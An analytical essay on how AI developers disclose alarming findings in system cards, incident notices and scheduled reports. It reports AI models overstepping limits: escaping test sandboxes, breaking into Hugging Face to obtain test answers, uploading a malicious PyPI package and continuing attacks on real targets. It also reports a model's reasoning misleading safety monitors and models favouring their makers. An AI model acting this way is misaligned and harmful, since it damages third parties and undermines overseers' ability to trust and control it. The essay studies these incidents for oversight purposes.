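The strongest objection to requiring developers to flag alarming findings is that they can flag so many that the flags stop helping readers. A flag is useful because most findings don't have one. For illustration, suppose a card contains 40 adverse findings, four of them serious, and a busy reader will follow up on only five. If the developer flags the four serious findings and one other, the reader will see all four. If the developer flags all 40 and the reader picks five at random, the reader will see an average of 0.5 serious findings.

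A developer that worries about blame has good reason to flag too much, because critics will punish it for failing to flag one finding but not for flagging 36 unnecessarily. The Supreme Court similarly warned in TSC that if the standard for disclosure were too low, frightened managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

Judge Stephen Williams made the same point about product labels in Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products (1988). A worker burned in a propane fire argued that the labels on the gas cylinders should have described more of the dangers. Williams wrote that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item".

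False alarms make people stop trusting whoever raises them. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings that reached the Dutch came from the deputy to Germany's intelligence chief and were correct when issued. But each postponement made the next warning less believable, and the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack of May 10, 1940. Grabo used this case to show that someone who gives warnings can lose credibility even without making a mistake.

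Ignoring a source that raises too many alarms can be rational. Let p be the chance that a flagged danger is real, C the cost of acting on it, and L the loss that acting would prevent. Acting is worthwhile on average if p is greater than C/L. If C is one-tenth of L, a reader should act when half of a developer's flags are real, but not when only one in 20 is. By adding weak flags, the developer can push p below the threshold and give readers who can't tell weak flags from strong ones a good reason to ignore both.

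By the same formula, a developer shouldn't flag only what is likely, because a small p is enough when L is enormous. Grabo thought that even an estimated 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. But she rejected always presenting the worst case, because analysts who did so would soon lose all credibility.

This objection defeats any rule that every adverse result should be prominent, but it supports a rule that the few worst should be, since 40 equally prominent findings help a reader no more than 40 unmarked ones. TSC's "would" instead of "might" and the medicine rule's focus on death and serious injury are both attempts to keep the number small. But somebody has to choose the worst results, and a developer choosing among its own failures has an interest in which ones are picked.

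### Not noticing and not being persuaded

People who don't respond to a finding have often noticed it, though those who want findings made more salient sometimes assume otherwise. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who concluded that American intelligence had given unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence leaders largely failed to recognise the warnings because they were pursuing other policies, some of which the warnings contradicted, so making the same reports more prominent might not have helped.

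Some officials may understand and believe a warning but still wait for someone else to act first, because acting is riskier for them personally. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that an official who acts on a warning that proves false suffers visible personal consequences, while one who ignores a warning that proves true shares the blame with colleagues, predecessors and the institution.

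Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a finding to the people who ought to care about it. In a hypothetical test, 100 people responsible for the security of AI agents read the ROME passage. Twenty already knew about the incident, and five of those had checked their own systems. Of the 80 who hadn't known, 20 decide to check after reading it. Not knowing had kept those 20 from checking. That leaves 75 people who now know about the incident and still don't plan to check, so more publicity is unlikely to change their minds.

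Some of the 75 might have good reasons. They may already block the kind of connection the agent opened, or think a tampered software package caused the incident. Long's post brought the incident to the attention of a very large audience, but it couldn't resolve the doubts of people who questioned whether the agent was responsible. They would need technical details the researchers had left out of the report.

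## Ways to make alarming findings stand out, and what they cost

Better presentation can help people who would otherwise miss a finding or not realise that it is serious, but it won't persuade those who have weighed the finding and decided to carry on.

### Listing the worst findings, and what got worse

The easiest change would be to list the five most adverse findings, in order of seriousness, on the card's first page. Each entry would need a plain sentence about what happened, the number of cases out of the total, and a page reference. A reporter with two hours could read the list, and someone who knows nothing about sandboxes could tell from the ranking what worried the developer most. The closest thing in Anthropic's September card is a paragraph on "several worrying behaviors", about 90 pages in.

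Nobody seems to have tested such a list on readers of system cards. Michels's study of company accounts suggests it would have some effect, but the managers in that study couldn't choose where a loss appeared, while a developer would rank its own failures. The developer could fill the list with problems it had already fixed, or with flattering ones such as excessive caution. Letting outside evaluators fill two of the five places in their own words would make this harder, but they could only report on what they had tested.

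A table of every safety measure on which the new model did worse than the last one leaves less to the developer's judgement. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, a LessWrong post, includes a weak version of this. Every card must describe at least one situation where the model did worse than a baseline, but a developer could satisfy that with a trivial example.

Outsiders have already made this kind of comparison by hand. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a review by a Norwegian research centre, which compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. According to the review, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and it was worse at resisting prompt injection and handling conversations about self-harm.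 Anthropic had reported all of this, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The reviewers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

A developer can still keep an alarming result out of the table by choosing a favorable baseline. Anthropic's September model was slightly more willing to bypass human approval than Opus 5 but less willing than Mythos 5, so the result would appear in a table that used Opus 5 as the baseline but not in one that used Mythos 5. The table can also miss slow declines. If it lists only drops of three points or more, a safety score could fall by two points with each of six releases, 12 points in total, without ever appearing. Comparing each model with the best earlier score would catch the decline at the second release.

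Chance causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If nothing has really changed but each of a card's 200 measures has a 5% chance of looking worse through luck, the table will contain about ten of them. Requiring statistical significance reduces that number, but it also lets a developer keep a real decline out of the table by running very few trials. A developer can also drop a measure, so the table should list discontinued measures too.

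### The incident notices of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. OpenAI and Anthropic published separate notices about these incidents instead of waiting to report them in a system card.

OpenAI's models were being tested in an isolated environment where they could install software packages only through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its production database to get them.

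Claude needed no such escape in the Anthropic incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it.

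| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent broke into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident in its tests of OpenAI models |
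| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its notice |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes a second notice |
| August 5 | A Meta spokesperson confirms a similar incident |
| August 7 | A US senator writes to Meta |

This is about the clearest case so far of an AI safety finding being acted on. Two days after learning of a rival's failure, Anthropic began checking itself for the same problem and found it. It then urged other companies to do similar reviews. By contrast, after Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its bioweapon filters, no rival announced that it had checked its own contractor platforms.

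News coverage was also fast, with Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) appearing the same day as Anthropic's notice. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported the story to a general audience, and The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* connected it to questions about liability and disclosure standards. The incident was the headline in all three. By contrast, news of the hidden safeguard in the June card had spread through bloggers such as Willison, and the early stories about the September launch did not lead with any of the card's adverse findings.

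The event itself probably mattered more than the format of the document, because a break-in with real victims is bigger news than a test result. Meta's incident became public through Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, a story based on people familiar with the matter, and the company's spokesperson then confirmed it in a short statement. Reporters still covered it widely. OECD's incident monitor, which took more than two months to list ROME, has an entry on Meta's incident dated the next day, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026).

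A detailed notice gives readers more to check. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed which model was involved or the fuller account of what happened inside the other company. Anthropic, by contrast, said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, named two of the three models, and described what each did when signs emerged that its target was real.

### How a notice can mislead

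The main drawback was haste. In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because Claude had believed the real internet was part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said Claude had ignored considerable evidence that the internet was real, and admitted it had been wrong to make such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

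Researchers tested the explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The most reassuring detail in the July notice was that Anthropic's most recent model stopped once it realised its target was real, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic. When researchers later reran that incident, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anyone who read only the July coverage would not know about the reruns.

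Notices can also make alarming findings easy to miss, as system cards do. OpenAI's second notice was titled "Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models", which gives no hint that anything went wrong. In it, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. A week earlier, OpenAI had added to its first notice that its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. There, OpenAI mentioned in brackets that models had also accessed "a few accounts" in other evaluations.

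Repetition weakens notices as well. On August 6, only 16 days after OpenAI's first notice, Willison (2026) introduced the news in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". If companies published a notice for every failed test, readers would soon treat them as they treat system cards. But a company that decides case by case what to publish can leave out whatever embarrasses it most. Anthropic now says it is setting up a regular process for reporting on model behaviour outside its system cards, with clear criteria for what it will report and when. Published criteria would at least let outsiders complain when a company breaks them.

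### Reports that don't wait for a launch

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Ryan Greenblatt acknowledges that system cards are established but considers other approaches "importantly better". One alternative is to report every few months, regardless of what the company is launching.

A schedule helps with the first two steps, publication and reading. It can cover models that a company uses only internally, which have no launch and may never get a card. It also takes some pressure off the staff who write the card, because an extra week of checking no longer delays a product. And readers don't have to choose between the safety results and the news about price and coding.

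Anthropic's risk reports are the main trial so far. The higher misalignment rating appeared in headlines in August but not in those early September stories. That is consistent with the argument for a schedule, although the rating was no longer new by then.

Reporting on a schedule delays findings. With quarterly reports, a finding that turns up at a random time waits about 45 days on average, and one that turns up just after the deadline waits three months. Customers may be using the model in the meantime. A company can also finish an awkward investigation just too late for the next report, or publish on a day when other news is drawing attention. Scheduled reports therefore work better alongside a short safety document at launch and prompt notices of serious incidents than as a replacement for them.

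### Standard formats and comparison tools

To compare companies, readers must first find the same subject in each document. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. It found 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. The paper proposes that documentation for every important model include 20 to 30 essential fields in a form that software can read.

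A fixed set of questions makes missing information easy to see. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* consists of numbered questions with a score for each. OpenAI scored zero on the first question, about how it acquires its training data, and the report prints the relevant paragraph from OpenAI's system card beside the score. Someone reading only the card might have taken that paragraph for an answer.

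Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models' documentation automatically. Describing deceptive behaviour was worth up to four points per model, and the documents lost 148 of the 200 available points. But the scores measure completeness, so a company that describes a result in detail gets full marks for that field whether the result is frightening or harmless. A reader looking for danger could easily misread a high score as good news.

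*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the problem that different readers need different things from the same evidence. It presents a tool with separate views for researchers and policy readers, covering more than 100,000 test results for 5,816 models. The tool also shows how seldom anyone checks a score, since only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-test pairings. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

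The tool works much better for scores than for events. No benchmark covers a model making up its user's approval, for example, so the tool has no row for it.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for outside evaluations that covers the evaluator's access, time, money and incentives, and the assumptions and limits of the work. METR's caveat about thresholds, which was in a footnote in Anthropic's September card, would go in its limitations field, where a reader of several audits would know to look.

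Free Systems' trading cards shorten system cards the most. Campsie and colleagues wanted to fit the most useful parts of hundreds of pages onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. They found that companies often run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings, and that claims such as OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model" are especially hard to compare. A small card can get a finding to people who would never open the original, but it has no room for the conditions of each test.

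Any tool that counts admitted problems will make a company that reports 40 look worse than one that reports four, even if the second company searched less thoroughly. Showing how much each company tested, next to what it found, would reduce this effect.

### Letting AI models do the reading

AI models can read a long system card through to the appendix without fatigue, and they are cheap to use. Mamirov and colleagues had three models judge each section, took the majority verdict, and scored all 50 sets of documentation for less than $3. If AI models reliably picked out alarming findings, length and placement would matter much less.

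There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether models keep adverse findings when they summarise a system card. One reason for caution, from related work, is that a model may favour its maker. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an evidence review written by ChatGPT, describes an audit by Lennart Finke and Stephen Casper of 21 models from seven companies. They used 206 negative news stories about AI companies to compare how a company's own models and other models described its controversies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their makers than other models were. They detected no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

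The same review cites a smaller study by Michael Conklin that found no systematic self-interest in 26 measurements covering legal, reputational and commercial questions. ChatGPT also included the result about OpenAI, its maker. When Claude reviewed a draft of the September alignment chapter, it raised two incidents that Anthropic had left out. A bias in average tone doesn't mean a model will hide a particular fact, especially if someone asks for it.

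An AI reader may also be too easily persuaded. When Anthropic tested some of its new automated monitors on the summer incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because that model's written reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake. A system card is full of reasoning about why a result isn't serious, which an AI reader could accept in the same way.

Automated searches can miss things for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic used AI to find the transcripts for its July review, but the search missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR, and it included a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage, and found nothing else as serious. This wider search was far more convincing than the first, but Anthropic ran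 it only because staff had happened to find the missed transcripts.

Researchers could test directly, and fairly simply, whether AI summaries preserve adverse findings. They could take a system card whose adverse findings specialists had already listed, ask several models for a 500-word summary, and count how many findings each summary kept with their qualifications. They could then repeat the test after moving findings from the front to page 100, and after swapping the company's name for a rival's. If a model kept 80% of the findings when the card appeared to be a rival's but 60% when it appeared to be its own maker's, the difference would be favouritism, whereas 60% in both cases would only show that the model summarised poorly.

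Until somebody runs that test, readers would do better to ask a model to list everything that got worse, with page numbers, than to ask for a summary, which will probably keep the developer's emphasis. They should also use models from more than one company. If everyone relies on the same model, they will all miss the same findings, and a developer could revise its draft until that model's summary was reassuring.

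### Organised scrutiny and the punishment of candour

A proposal on LessWrong for organised outside scrutiny starts from a forecast that system cards will get worse. AI may soon write them well enough for staff to rely on it, while still getting things wrong. Companies will also keep more of their evidence secret. The main worry is that companies will have the most reason to mislead when the truth matters most, because an honest card becomes more likely to prompt government intervention as models become more dangerous.

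AI could also have the opposite effect, since it can rerun experiments and check far more transcripts than people can. The evidence so far is mixed. Simula's reviewers found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about training data contaminated with test questions, whereas xAI published its first extensive documentation only in August.

Under the proposal, reviewers would check whether each new card's conclusions follow from the evidence and whether something else, such as evaluation awareness, could explain a good result. They would send each section to people who know the subject, including whoever designed the test. They would also keep a list of improvements for companies to make and publicise what they found. A permanent organisation could do all this and help officials understand the cards. This would strengthen recognition and passing on, the two links that now depend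 heavily on a few relay readers.

Reviewers who need access or money from a company may go easy on it. A commenter on Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* compared the problem to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about Enron because it didn't want to lose a valuable client. Illinois will face a version of this problem in 2028. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), that is when large developers must start commissioning independent audits and publishing summaries. Reviewers who work only from public documents avoid the conflict of interest, but they can't see what a company left out.

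The proposal's most important warning is that a company should not face more hostility for a poor system card than for no card. Otherwise scrutiny would hurt the companies that publish most and encourage the others to keep quiet. Suppose disclosing an incident brings a company 10 units of trouble, while exposure by somebody else brings 30. If the chance of exposure is 20%, silence brings 6 units on average, so a company that cares only about avoiding trouble will say nothing. It would disclose if the trouble from disclosure were halved to 5 units, or if the chance of exposure rose to 50%, which would raise the average trouble from silence to 15.

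Companies that disclosed incidents met some hostility in the summer. Constellation Research asked in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure was a "real worry or marketing". Two days after Meta confirmed its incident, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) thanked the company for sharing its preliminary findings, then sent it 18 questions to answer within a month. The questions were reasonable, and a model hacking a real company ought to prompt some. But a company with a similar incident that nobody knew about would not have received them.

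*Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, another LessWrong post, argues that the stakes are too high and companies' incentives too bad for leniency. Reviewers can accept that and still avoid punishing candour if they press silent companies at least as hard. The proposal is to do this within each criticism. For example, a reviewer who objects to Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters would add that OpenAI and Google have not revealed whether their own contractor platforms had the same gap, and call on them to answer. Blunt Rochester asked a similar question in the letter, which was whether Meta's models had gained unauthorised access before and, if so, why the company had not disclosed it. Sending that question to every large developer would take little effort, and the companies that had published nothing would have the most to explain.
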